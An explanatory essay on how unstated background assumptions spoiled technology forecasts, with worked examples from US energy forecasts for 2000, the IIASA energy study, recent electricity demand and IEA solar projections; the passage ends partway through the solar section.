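# Unstated assumptions in failed technology forecasts

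## What a background assumption is and how it can spoil a forecast

Technology forecasting means predicting what new technologies will be able to do, when they will arrive and how quickly they will spread. People have done it for over a century, but it became an organised discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which fields of research would matter to its armed forces. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* dates the discipline to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the Army Air Forces from a committee under Theodore von Karman. Companies took up the practice in the 1960s and 1970s. Today a utility deciding whether to build a power station needs a forecast of energy prices, which depends on a forecast of demand.

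Many technology forecasts have gone badly wrong. Sometimes the forecaster misjudged the trend under study. In other cases the forecaster got that trend about right, but a background condition that nobody had thought to question changed.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what its maker expects to happen, by when, and ideally with what probability. It must be possible to check. The encyclopedia article *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic* excludes predictions that are too vague to refute or that depend on wholly improbable conditions.

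A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated conditions hold, with no claim that they will. *Why forecast*, a piece on economic forecasting, contrasts an unconditional forecast, which gives the date of a person's death, with a conditional one, which gives the number of years smoking would take off that person's life. The conditional forecast can be correct even if the person never smokes. A scenario is looser than a forecast or a projection. It is a connected account of one way the future could go, written to explore the consequences, and its author may not think it likely.

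These distinctions matter when someone measures a forecast's accuracy. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, gives the example of a warming calculation that assumes governments fail to enact the Kyoto Protocol. If they do more than that, the gap between the calculated and the actual temperature is not a forecast error in the ordinary sense. In practice, readers tend to ignore such assumptions. The US Census Bureau publishes several population projections and marks the middle one as "preferred". Most users treat that one as the Bureau's forecast, as Mulder (2002) did in *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* when she scored the Bureau's record, because the Bureau considers it the most likely.

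A background assumption is something that a forecast depends on and that the forecaster expects to stay true, usually without saying so. For example, someone forecasting a country's electricity demand assumes that its steelworks will keep using the same amount of power per tonne of steel. If that changes, the forecast could be wrong. The forecaster also expects the country to keep its name, but that isn't a background assumption, because a new name wouldn't affect demand.

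### A thirty-year example

Suppose an economist wants to know how much energy a country will use in thirty years. Energy use equals output multiplied by energy per unit of output:

E = Y × (E/Y)

A forecaster studies output carefully and concludes that it will grow 3% a year. She has no reason to expect the ratio of energy use to output, E/Y, to change, so she leaves it unchanged. In her forecast, energy use therefore grows as fast as output and after thirty years reaches 1.03³⁰ = 2.43 times its starting level.

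If output grows exactly as she forecast but the ratio of energy use to output falls 2% a year, then after thirty years the ratio is 0.98³⁰ = 0.545 of its old value. Energy use rises to only 2.43 × 0.545 = 1.32 times its old level. Her forecast is about 1.8 times the actual figure, even though she was right about growth.

The forecast is too high by a factor of 1/0.98ᵗ after t years, regardless of output. That is an overshoot of about 11% after five years, 22% after ten, 50% after twenty and 83% after thirty. Reviewers at the five-year mark would find a modest overshoot, which they might attribute to something like a mild winter.

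Giving a range for the growth rate, the usual way of admitting doubt, would not have helped her either, because the growth rate was the one number she had right. Had she allowed for growth of 2% to 4%, she would have published a range of 1.81 to 3.24, and the true figure is well below 1.81.

### Three ways for the background to move

The ratio in the example is a relation between two quantities, output and energy. Economists speak of structural change when such a relation changes, and not only the quantities themselves. Electricity demand is a current example. Many electricity companies have long forecast it from the growth of GDP and population, but E3's *Large loads and data centers*, a consultancy note, points out that those methods were not designed with data centres in mind. A region's demand can now grow a great deal without matching growth in population or income.

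A forecast can also fail in a simpler way, when the relationships it relies on hold but the forecaster treats as constant a quantity that changes. For example, a forecaster may know how drivers respond to the price of petrol but assume that the price will stay the same. If the price doubles, the forecast will be wrong, but entering the new price will correct it. The Census Bureau made this kind of error with immigration. In nearly all the projections from 1963 to 1994 that Mulder examined, it held net immigration constant while the actual figure rose. On average, the projected figure was 21% too low after five years and 50% too low after twenty, though poor starting figures account for part of the gap.

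Economists can measure this kind of damage when forecasters write their assumptions down, but unwritten assumptions leave no comparable record. In *Conditional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Glas and Heinisch (2021) used surveys of professional forecasters and found that participants could considerably improve their economic forecasts by reducing their errors about outside conditions such as oil prices and interest rates. In *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) found that standard regression understates how much such errors matter, especially errors about world trade, though the effect of oil price errors on GDP forecasts remained ambiguous.

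The remaining way is interaction, where one trend alters another that the forecaster treated as separate. It can mislead even someone who has learned the lesson of the thirty-year example. Suppose firms save energy mainly by replacing old machines, and replace them faster when business is good, so that each 1% of growth lowers the ratio by two-thirds of a percent. At 3% growth the ratio falls 2% a year, as before, and a forecaster looking at the record sees two steady trends. Then growth slows to 1%. If he assumes the ratio will keep falling 2% a year, he will calculate that energy use drops to 0.74 of its starting level after thirty years. In fact the ratio's fall slows along with growth, and energy use ends at 1.10 times the starting level. His forecast is a third too low, although he measured both trends correctly.

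Policy is the most common source of such interactions. Ascher's 2005 survey notes that the early Club of Rome models, which projected population, industry and resources far into the future, left out any response to greatly increased pollution or resource depletion. Governments do respond to such problems, and their responses change the trends. The environmental writer David Bella made the general point, quoted in *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range energy forecasts. People can change the environment one piece at a time with little understanding of the rest, but to foresee the consequences they have to examine the combined effect of many changes.

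Which of these labels fits a failure depends partly on what the forecaster included in the model. If the ratio in the example fell because fuel became more expensive and firms economised in their usual way, a model that included the fuel price would show that a quantity had moved but the structure had not changed. The labels can therefore guide where to look, but they don't classify the events themselves.

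### Core assumptions and constancy

The political scientist William Ascher made the best-known case that a forecast's core assumptions matter more to its accuracy than the choice of method. By core assumptions he meant the forecaster's basic picture of the setting in which a trend unfolds. His book *Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economics, energy, transport and technology. In the thirty-year example, the economist could replace her one-line formula with a model of ten thousand equations, but if the equations kept energy per unit of output constant, she would still get 2.43.

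Ascher also gave the name "assumption drag" to forecasters' continued use of assumptions that newer data have contradicted. The Census Bureau's birth forecasts fit the description closely, although Mulder does not use the term. American fertility peaked in 1957 and then declined, but between 1963 and 1972 the Bureau still expected it to stay at baby-boom levels. Its 1970 series overshot the number of births by an average of 29% over the first five years and 37% over the first ten. The Bureau may have taken the first few years of decline for a pause, with couples putting off children they would have later, but by 1970 fertility had been declining for thirteen years.

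Mulder then compared the Bureau's forecasts with a naive alternative that assumed no change from current figures. For births, the naive version beat every Bureau series before 1974. Over the first ten years of a forecast, its typical error was about 495,000 births a year, against 1.2 million for the Bureau. From 1974 on, the Bureau did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. The Bureau's mistake was to fix fertility at an outdated level, rather than to hold something fixed at all, since the naive version held everything fixed.

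Nearly every statistical forecast depends on the assumption that something will stay constant. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, complained that statisticians tend to forget this assumption, or at least fail to make it explicit, and so raise expectations that they cannot meet. Forecasters make the assumption whenever they apply a pattern from past data to future years. Extrapolation, which extends a measured past trend into the future, is the simplest case, and the National Academies survey warns that it becomes harder to do usefully when the forces behind the trend change substantially.

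In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became the most famous futurist of the 1960s, and Anthony Wiener considered how likely it is that nothing important changes. They made what they called surprise-free projections, which extend current trends as sensibly as present knowledge allows. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which mainly scores the book's list of predicted inventions, quotes their caveats at length. Kahn and Wiener wrote that the surprise-free future could be "most probable" and "still be quite improbable". Among a thousand possible futures, it might have a probability of much less than one in a hundred and still be more likely than each of the other 999.

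Kahn and Wiener thought that almost any day might bring a turning point, and that at least one was likely over several decades. If, for illustration, each year carried an independent 5% chance of one, the chance of none would be about 60% over a decade but only 18% over the book's span of thirty-three years. Anyone who reads a surprise-free projection as a forecast is therefore predicting something that Kahn and Wiener themselves thought unlikely.

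There is a more formal way to put the difficulty. Craig and colleagues borrow it from Hodges and Dewar, two analysts who asked when a modeller can hope to validate a model, that is, to show that its predictions deserve high confidence. They required four things of the situation under study:

1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
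4. It allows the collection of ample and accurate data.

Satellite navigation works because the relations that govern orbits stay constant over time and under outside conditions. Long-range energy forecasts lack both kinds of constancy. Over thirty years people invent things and rearrange their economies, so the relations a modeller measured at the start, such as energy per unit of output, may not hold at the end. A war, an embargo or a new law can also change how everybody in the model behaves, even if the model leaves it out. Better data and faster computers do not fix either problem, because both lie in the situation being forecast. Craig and colleagues observe that the longer a forecast runs, the more likely it is that some event will change the underlying relations. They still think long-range models are worth building for bookkeeping, teaching and thinking problems through, but they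 do not list accurate prediction among the uses.

### Why nobody writes them down

One reason forecasters do not list their background assumptions is that their colleagues share them. A reviewer will object to a growth figure that looks too high, but is unlikely to question a premise that the reviewer also holds. Agreement between forecasts then looks like confirmation. Ascher cautions in the 2005 survey that it need not be, because environmental forecasters commonly share outlooks, methods and data. For example, five teams that all hold the ratio constant will all get results close to 2.43.

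An assumption is also harder to notice when it has held for a long time. If a ratio has barely moved in forty years, a statistician has no past episode from which to estimate what happens when it falls. Testing the model against history does not help much either. Ascher argues that modellers choose their parameters to match past patterns, so a good match is no evidence that the parameters will stay the same.

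Forecasting methods often have no place for background assumptions. A forecaster can test how sensitive a result is by varying the numbers in the model, but this cannot test an assumption that nobody entered as a number. Large models may contain the assumption somewhere, but Craig and colleagues warn that "deeply buried assumptions" can drive the headline results in ways that are hard to understand. In economics, *Fixed Models in a Changing World* finds that the assumption of no structural change enters twice, once when economists write down a model with a constant structure and again when they estimate it as though the structure had been constant.

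That essay also considers the obvious defence, that forecasters claim only that a constant model approximates one stable period. The defence is coherent, but it suits a forecast for next year much better than one for thirty years ahead, because the longer forecast will probably extend beyond the period for which the approximation was good. Even research on forecast error tends to leave the assumption of stability unquestioned. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter by economists who work on unforeseeable change, the leading explanations of systematic forecasting errors are slow information and psychological bias, and both still assume that the process behind the data is stable.

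## Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

During the 1960s and 1970s, government departments, universities and research institutes published dozens of forecasts of US energy use in 2000, a year they favoured because it was a round number. Craig and colleagues compared those forecasts with the outcome. The country used about 103 exajoules in 2000. (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the energy in 160 million barrels of oil.) This was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters published in the 1970s.

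### Energy and output in step

For several decades before 1973, American energy use rose almost in step with economic output, and Dupree and West expected this to continue. Their 1972 forecast for the Department of the Interior was the government's last official forecast for 2000 before the oil shocks. They expected energy use to grow 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades, and to reach 201 exajoules. Actual use in 2000 was 103 exajoules, just over half that. Their numbers imply a starting level of about 75 exajoules, so use grew only about 1.2% a year over the twenty-eight years.

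In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil rose steeply, then jumped again in 1979. Firms and households that had paid little attention to energy began to save it, and legislators passed efficiency standards for cars, appliances and buildings. Output kept growing, but energy use no longer kept pace. Shell responded more readily because its planners had already imagined such a crisis in their scenarios. Still, Craig and colleagues think nobody could have known for certain that an oil shock would come, or when.

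In 1975 Dupree and a new co-author lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules to allow for higher prices and new policies, but it was still 67% too high. This looks like assumption drag, but they had only about two years of new data and would have had difficulty telling a lasting change from a recession.

The engineer Chauncey Starr made a similar forecast by plotting energy use against gross national product. The postwar points lay close to a straight line, which he extended. He assumed that energy use would keep following this line and that the economy would keep growing at its postwar rate. Both assumptions failed after 1973, when energy use fell below the line and economic growth slowed.

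### The right prices and the wrong total

The economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed nearly correct prices for oil and electricity but still overestimated energy use in 2000 by 63%. Their 1979 forecast of 168 exajoules came from an econometric model, a set of equations that estimate from past data how people respond to prices and incomes. They assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both figures were close to the actual prices.

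If a forecast got energy prices right but consumption wrong, the error probably lay in how it related the two. Craig and colleagues cite a test of this by Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner, who examined forecasts of the same type made in 1980. Those models give the correct consumption for 2000 only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's team attributed this to the way the models handled technical progress. Roughly speaking, higher energy prices in such a model make people use less energy but don't lead anyone to design more efficient appliances.

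The path of prices probably mattered too. Oil was very expensive around 1981, but its price had fallen by more than half by 1986, so a forecast that was right about the price in 2000 could still miss the peak in between. That peak could have a lasting effect on energy use, because houses insulated in 1981 stayed insulated when oil became cheap again.

In 1979, a team under Sam Schurr at the research institute Resources for the Future expected the energy that Americans used to heat their homes to fall by 10% by 2000. Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, reviewed the forecast and found that this energy use fell by about 23%, although the population grew faster and energy was cheaper than the team had assumed. Joskow thinks the likely reasons are appliance standards, efficiency labels and new building codes.

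### Limits that forecasters missed or imagined

Starr made a second extrapolation, from electricity's share of the country's energy. The share of primary energy (fuel before conversion losses) that went into power stations had been growing 2.6% a year for decades. Extended to 2000, this trend gave a share of 50%, but the actual share was 33%. The same trend would have reached 100%, the maximum possible, in about 2027. Starr did not discuss when the growth might slow, and his analysis did not include prices. Craig and colleagues say that extrapolations like this, together with optimistic estimates of what nuclear power would cost, led to massive overestimates of the need for power stations.

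The California Energy Commission handled the same kind of limit much better. Air conditioning reached homes in the Sacramento valley in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household there had it. Anyone who extrapolated the growth in electricity use for cooling was tacitly assuming that many homes still lacked it. The Commission counted the homes and correctly concluded that growth would slow. Total electricity use for home air conditioning in the state barely changed between 1975 and 1999. The Commission's argument also had a background assumption, that people would not build much larger houses or keep them much colder.

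Some forecasters wrongly assumed that a limit was fixed. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued from the size of England's coal deposits that the country must either burn its coal quickly or decline slowly. He did not foresee oil. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that the Club of Rome made famous, treated economically usable resources as a fixed stock, so its computer model tended to collapse as the stock ran out. When critics added innovation and substitution to the model, that tendency disappeared. Starr and the *Limits* team seem to have made opposite mistakes, but both needed to check whether the limit was real and how far away it was.

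### Splitting the error

The identity from the thirty-year example can show how much of a 95% overshoot came from errors in forecast output and how much from errors in forecast energy per unit of output, which energy researchers call energy intensity.

According to Joskow, American energy intensity, the ratio of energy use to output, fell by about 36% between the late 1970s and 2000. A forecaster who missed only that fall would have overestimated energy use in 2000 by a factor of 1/0.64, or 1.56. Dupree and West overestimated it by a factor of 1.95. The remaining factor of 1.25 (1.95/1.56) comes from slower growth in output than they forecast and any fall in intensity before the late 1970s. So most of their error came from energy intensity.

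The 1979 studies did much better, because both teams expected energy intensity to fall by about a third. Schurr's team forecast 114 quads for 2000 and Landsberg's about 120, against an actual figure of just under 100. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or 1.055 exajoules.) Output grew 3.2% a year, the rate Schurr's team had assumed, so the growth assumption does not explain the error. Intensity fell 36% rather than the forecast 33%, but that difference would produce an overshoot of only about 5%, and the actual overshoots were 15% to 20%. The rest may come partly from the starting figures, since Joskow could not match some of the Schurr team's base-year numbers to official data.

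Schurr's team also gave a range, from 100 to 140 quads. The outcome fell just outside it.

The sectors tell a different story from the total:

| Sector | Schurr team's forecast for 2000 (quads) | Actual (quads) |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Commercial | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Industrial | 47.4 | 32.6 |
| Transportation | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 114 | 99 |

For much of industry, the team assumed that manufacturing would grow 20% faster than the economy. It grew more slowly, and its share of output fell from 22.5% in 1978 to 15.8% in 2000. The most energy-hungry branches, such as metals and paper, shrank even as a share of manufacturing. This structural change has little to do with efficiency, because a country that makes less steel uses less energy per dollar of output even if its steelworks never improve.

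The forecast erred in the other direction on transport. The team expected the distance Americans drove to rise 38% between 1976 and 2000, and it rose by about 150%. The team also assumed that every passenger vehicle would meet the legal standard of 27.5 miles per gallon. The average in actual use was 22.0, in part because buyers moved to sport utility vehicles, which the law counted as light trucks and held to a looser standard. In the early 1980s, recent data had suggested much lower fuel use. Resources for the Future's *US energy priorities* records that Americans burned 11.2% less gasoline in 1980 than in 1978, mostly because of higher prices. Landsberg expected a car that got 27.5 miles per gallon to look out of date by 1985. He was extrapolating from a change that had only just begun, and it stalled when fuel became cheap.

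Without the shortfall in transport, the total would have been much further out. The same thing happened in later official projections, where researchers have measured it more carefully. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, examined the projections that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, had published almost every year since 1982. They separated three sources of error:

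- a wrong estimate of energy use in the starting year
- ordinary year-to-year variation, such as a cold winter, which the EIA does not try to predict
- a wrong trend

Starting figures contributed little to the forecasts' errors. Projections up to about seven years ahead missed the total by around 2%, and variation and trend each caused about half of that. Further out, errors from trend became two to three times as large as those from variation.

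The EIA's projections of total energy use ten to thirteen years ahead were off by an average of only about 4%. But at ten years or more, they overestimated economic output by over 15% and underestimated energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, by over 15%. Errors of that size nearly cancel (1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98). Correcting the output figure alone would have made the projection of total energy use much worse.

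In 1972 forecasters assumed that energy intensity would not fall, but in the 1980s and 1990s the EIA assumed that it would fall faster than it did. O'Neill and Desai offer several possible reasons without choosing between them. The EIA may have been too optimistic about efficiency, or may have underestimated how much more energy people use as they grow richer. It may also have overestimated energy prices, which would lower consumption in the model. The last explanation has some support, since most analysts after 1980 expected oil prices to keep rising, and 1980 forecasts of the 1990 price were two to three times too high. O'Neill and Desai cite those oil forecasts as a case of assumption drag.

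Researchers found no sign that the US Energy Information Administration's projections had improved since 1982, even after it replaced its model in 1994. *An Evaluation of Errors in US Energy Forecasts*, which covers 1982 to 2003, reports that small errors in total energy use masked much larger errors in individual sectors, which cancelled out.

### Right for partly wrong reasons

*Resources in America's Future*, which Landsberg and two colleagues at Resources for the Future published in 1963, is the best-known example of a forecast whose errors cancelled out. It covered every major resource the country would need until 2000, and its figure for energy use in 1980 was about right.

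Landsberg later examined why his team's projection had matched actual American energy use in about 1980. The team had assumed steady growth from 1960. Actual use grew faster than that until the early 1970s and much more slowly after the oil embargo, so it happened to meet the projection in about 1980. The two then diverged again, and the team's middle projection for 2000, 141 exajoules, was 37% too high. The match in 1980 was therefore not good evidence that the projection for 2000 would be accurate.

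Landsberg (1985), in *Energy in Transition*, wrote that as far as he knew, none of the 1963 study's two dozen or so contributors had ever gone back to it. He concluded that forecasters are captives of the time in which they write, and usually don't notice. He wrote that getting the total right "can be quite an ego trip", but O'Neill and Desai quote his warning that nobody can count on errors to offset each other, because they can also compound. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling (2003)* cites his review as a model and criticizes forecasters for rarely doing anything like it. The 1963 study's main question was whether the country would have enough natural resources to keep growing. Its answer was a qualified yes, which Newell, writing for RFF sixty years later, judged largely correct.

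In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins published a scenario in which the United States moved to what he called soft energy paths, with much greater efficiency and a shift to renewable sources. It came closer than almost any other forecast to actual American energy use in 2000. Almost all the others were far higher. Some years later, researchers asked nearly 200 energy experts to grade major energy studies from 1972 to 1980. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E for analytical quality, the lowest mark available, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus.

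Lovins was right on his main point, that the country could use far less energy than the official forecasts implied, but other parts of his scenario did not come true. He expected energy use to be falling by the end of the century. It rose from 87 exajoules in 1990 to 103 in 2000, and his falling projection crossed the rising actual figure at about that time. His fuel mix was also wrong. He expected renewables to supply about 26% of energy in 2000, but they supplied 7%. His scenario included no nuclear power, but the country had about a hundred reactors running. (The shares that Craig and colleagues print do not add up to 100% for either mix, so this section omits the others.) Solar power grew quickly only after 2000, and forecasters then underestimated it.

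An accurate forecast of demand can also fail to help the people relying on it. The California Energy Commission's forecasts of peak demand since 1988 had generally been within 5%, and tended to be too high, yet many people blamed it for failing to foresee demand when the state had blackouts in 2000 and 2001. The assumption that enough power would be available was wrong. A dry winter cut hydroelectric output in the Northwest, neighbouring states had less to spare, and many plants shut down at the same time. Utilities had to buy on the spot market while their customers still paid low fixed prices, and suppliers found ways to manipulate the market. Each of these problems was conceivable, but almost nobody in the market had considered them together.

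### A large model on a hand calculator

The largest energy study of the period suggests that elaborate models don't protect against simple assumptions. Between 1973 and 1980 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East–West research centre near Vienna, studied the world's energy supply for the next fifty years. The work took 225 person-years and cost $6.5 million. The team divided the world into seven regions and linked three computer models of demand, supply and investment. One widely publicised conclusion was that the world would have to build a nuclear power station every few days for fifty years.

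Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, describes how he tried to rebuild the supply results from the inputs, with a calculator and no equations. For oil in the region that included Western Europe and Japan, he did the following:

1. He took the study's assumed costs, which put domestic oil in three classes at about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel.
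2. He used the cheapest class first, at the highest yearly rate the study allowed, until it ran out in the early 2020s.
3. He then moved on to the next class and did the same.
4. He added imports at the maximum that the study allowed.

The curve he plotted almost exactly matched the model's published results. The same procedure worked for gas and coal, where the model's output was the upper limit the team had entered. Each run of the supply model required about 1,600 constraint variables, yet its results on the main questions just reproduced the assumptions.

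Keepin also found that small changes in the inputs could greatly change the results. The large role of the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns, depended on the team's assumption that it would have a 2% cost advantage starting twenty-five years later. Nobody can know relative costs that far ahead to within 2%. He concluded that the supply projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

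Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied on behalf of the study, which Wolf Häfele had led. They said Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which the team had used only to keep a huge set of numbers consistent across regions and fuels, not to predict anything. They argued that a cost-minimizing model always reaches some of its limits, and that finding out which ones is hard but retracing the answer afterward is trivial: "There is nothing easier than a solved problem." They also pointed out that Keepin had taken the study's energy demand as given, so he had reproduced only the supply side.

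The reply is partly fair, because the ceilings were not arbitrary. Specialists had worked out how much coal each region could mine and ship. But the reply doesn't really address Keepin's main point. Häfele and Rogner argued, for instance, that coal could not replace nuclear power in Western Europe and Japan if nuclear became more expensive, because coal was already at its maximum. That maximum was itself an input, so anyone who wanted to know whether the world needed all those reactors had to examine the ceilings on coal without the computer's help.

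### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast that proved badly wrong can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it changed what people did. If a forecaster warns of a shortage and people respond by saving energy, the shortage never comes, but the warning did its job. Craig and colleagues take this defence seriously, citing evidence from interviews in the early 1980s that some energy studies of the 1970s influenced policy.

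The defence works in a particular case only if people acted because of the forecast and their actions changed the outcome. Dupree and West's forecast fails this test, because an embargo moved energy use off the predicted path within about two years. Landsberg's 1979 team has a better claim, since Joskow finds that many of its recommendations, such as lifting price controls on oil and gas, later became policy. But the team had already allowed for some of the response, and energy prices ended up lower than it expected, which should have raised consumption. A forecaster can offer this defence after any overshoot, so it explains the error only if there is evidence about who acted and why.

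A forecast can also help to bring about what it describes. California, and later the federal government, adopted efficiency standards based on the California Energy Commission's argument that electricity growth would slow. The standards reduced demand further, and utilities cancelled many planned power stations. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission had used the opposite forecast, that electricity demand would keep growing as it had in the past, to make the case for nuclear power. This worked for a time, and utilities and the government subsidised early plants. Then demand growth dropped after 1973, costs did not fall as promised and orders dried up. Joskow reports that utilities eventually cancelled about half of the nuclear plants that were planned or under construction in 1979.

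### Electricity demand in the 2020s

Recent American forecasters have made the opposite mistake. From about 2007 the country's electricity use hardly grew for well over a decade, and many planners came to treat flat demand as normal. If output grows 2% a year, however, electricity use stays flat only if electricity per dollar of output falls by about 2% a year. Unlike Dupree and West, who held this ratio fixed, the planners assumed it would keep falling at a steady rate, which depended on continuing gains in efficiency and no large new use of electricity.

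Planners raised their forecasts as data centres, many of them built for AI, became a large new use of electricity. TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the EIA's June outlook, gives American electricity use as a record 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and a forecast 4,271 billion in 2026, a rise of 1.8%. By October the EIA expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Use is growing fastest in the commercial sector, which includes data centres. It rose 2.9% there in 2025, compared with 0.7% in industry, and the EIA forecast a further 3.7% rise in commercial use in 2026.

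The same split gives a very different result for 2026. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that output will grow 2.1% that year, almost the same as electricity use. If both forecasts hold, electricity use per dollar of output will barely change.

A forecast that is too low causes different problems from one that is too high, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. According to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026. Even so, PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, fell short in its auction to secure capacity for 2028 and 2029. According to a December report on the EIA's generation forecast (EconoTimes, 2026), the auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts below what it needs for reliable supply.

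It is not clear how long the growth will last, and a planner who extends the trend of the last few years risks repeating the mistake of 1972. *Watch Those Assumptions!* (Pielke, 2026) compares current forecasts, which differ widely. The consultancy ICF expects peak electricity demand in the United States to rise 14% by 2030 and 54% by 2050, and Deloitte expects it to rise 26% by 2035. The International Energy Agency expects no growth in North American energy demand up to 2050. The agency's forecast covers all energy and the consultancies' forecasts cover only peak electricity demand, so both could be correct, although Pielke says they cannot be. If Americans replace petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones, electricity use can rise while total energy use stays level. The agency's forecast would then depend on how quickly they do so, and on data centres not using up the savings.

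## Projections of solar power

Industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil embargo to coordinate their response to oil supply crises. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* presents scenarios for the world's energy supply over the next few decades. For most of this century, the *Outlook* has projected far less solar power than the world went on to build.

Analysts measure solar capacity, the panels' output in full sun, in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW, but it runs day and night, so in a year it produces several times as much electricity as 1 GW of panels.

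### The record

Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) compared the 1994 to 2014 editions with what people actually built. Their study was for the Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and parliamentarians that has long criticised the agency. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports their finding that the 2010 edition projected 180 GW of solar capacity for 2024, a figure the world passed in January 2015.

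The table compares this and some later projections with the outcome. The 605 GW figure for 2025 is the agency's own count, from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

| Edition and scenario | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total in 2024 | About 2,200 GW in 2024 |
| 2018, central scenario | Additions shrink to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
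| 2022, central scenario | About 3,000 GW in total in 2030 | Passed 3,000 GW in early 2026 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025, current policies | About 540 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025, stated policies | About 650 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |

The 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2025 projections come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The last two rows cannot yet be counted as errors because 2035 is nine years away.

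Some of the gap comes from how countries count capacity. Some report the capacity of the panels and others the smaller capacity of the equipment that feeds the grid. De l'Epine (2026), who tracks the market for the agency's solar research programme, says this mixture still confuses the statistics. The choice can change a figure by perhaps 10% to 30%, which is too little to explain a factor of twelve but matters for the net-zero row. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW of additions in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). By that count, the world has already exceeded the rate that the agency's most ambitious 2022 scenario reached only in 2040.

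The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who wrote in pv magazine about their 2025 study of every edition from 1993 to 2022. The big errors were in renewables, above all solar.

### What the agency held fixed

The agency's solar projections kept the same shape for years. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that overlays successive editions. In each edition, projected yearly additions stay roughly at the latest level. Each year the agency raised the starting point to match the new data, then projected flat additions again. This is an unusual form of assumption drag, because the agency updated the data but not the assumed trend.

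The agency projected near-constant additions because it held other things fixed, most importantly policy. Its central scenario, called New Policies in 2018 and now Stated Policies, roughly assumes that governments do what they have already firmly planned. After the 2018 edition, the agency defended its numbers in an article, *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* It calculated that the combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year, less than the 97 GW installed worldwide in 2017. Growth at the recent rate of 27% a year would instead mean installing more than 200 GW in 2020 and more than 2,100 GW in 2030, an unprecedented scale of construction.

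The same article contains a good reason not to hold the targets fixed. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW for 2020. It had raised this to 105 GW by the end of 2016, and by the time of the article there was talk of 210 GW or more. The agency itself attributed China's success to a "virtuous cycle" of policy support and falling costs. Forecasters who hold current targets fixed are assuming that this cycle stops when they publish.

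The extrapolation that the agency thought implausible was much too high for 2020 but nearly right for 2025. Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW in 2017 gives 199 GW in 2020, when the world added only about 140 GW, and 656 GW in 2025, when it added 605 GW by the agency's count and 664 GW by the industry's.

An article in the trade magazine PES complained that the *Outlook* also relied on badly outdated costs for solar electricity. Its figure for the United States and Europe in 2012 was 23 to 24 cents a kilowatt-hour, two to three times the market price when the article appeared. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) quotes an analyst who expected the cost of solar systems to keep falling 5% to 10% a year, while the agency assumed 4%. Other energy models go further and set a cost floor, a price below which a technology cannot fall however much of it people build.

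Koomey suspects that the agency's model also limited how much solar and wind power a grid can take. He recalls that in a 1999 study of the US government's main energy model, he and his colleagues found three layers of such limits, which kept wind power out even under high carbon taxes. He could not confirm that the agency's model had them, and if it did, it is odd that they took effect in the first year of every projection.

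The agency's argument about grids was more careful. Solar panels all produce at midday, so each additional one earns less as their share grows. The agency calculated that new solar plants in India would be cheaper than coal plants by 2025, but would become less competitive after 2030, with solar above 10% of supply, even though their costs kept falling. The effect is real, and it is also a problem for those who extrapolate growth, as discussed below.

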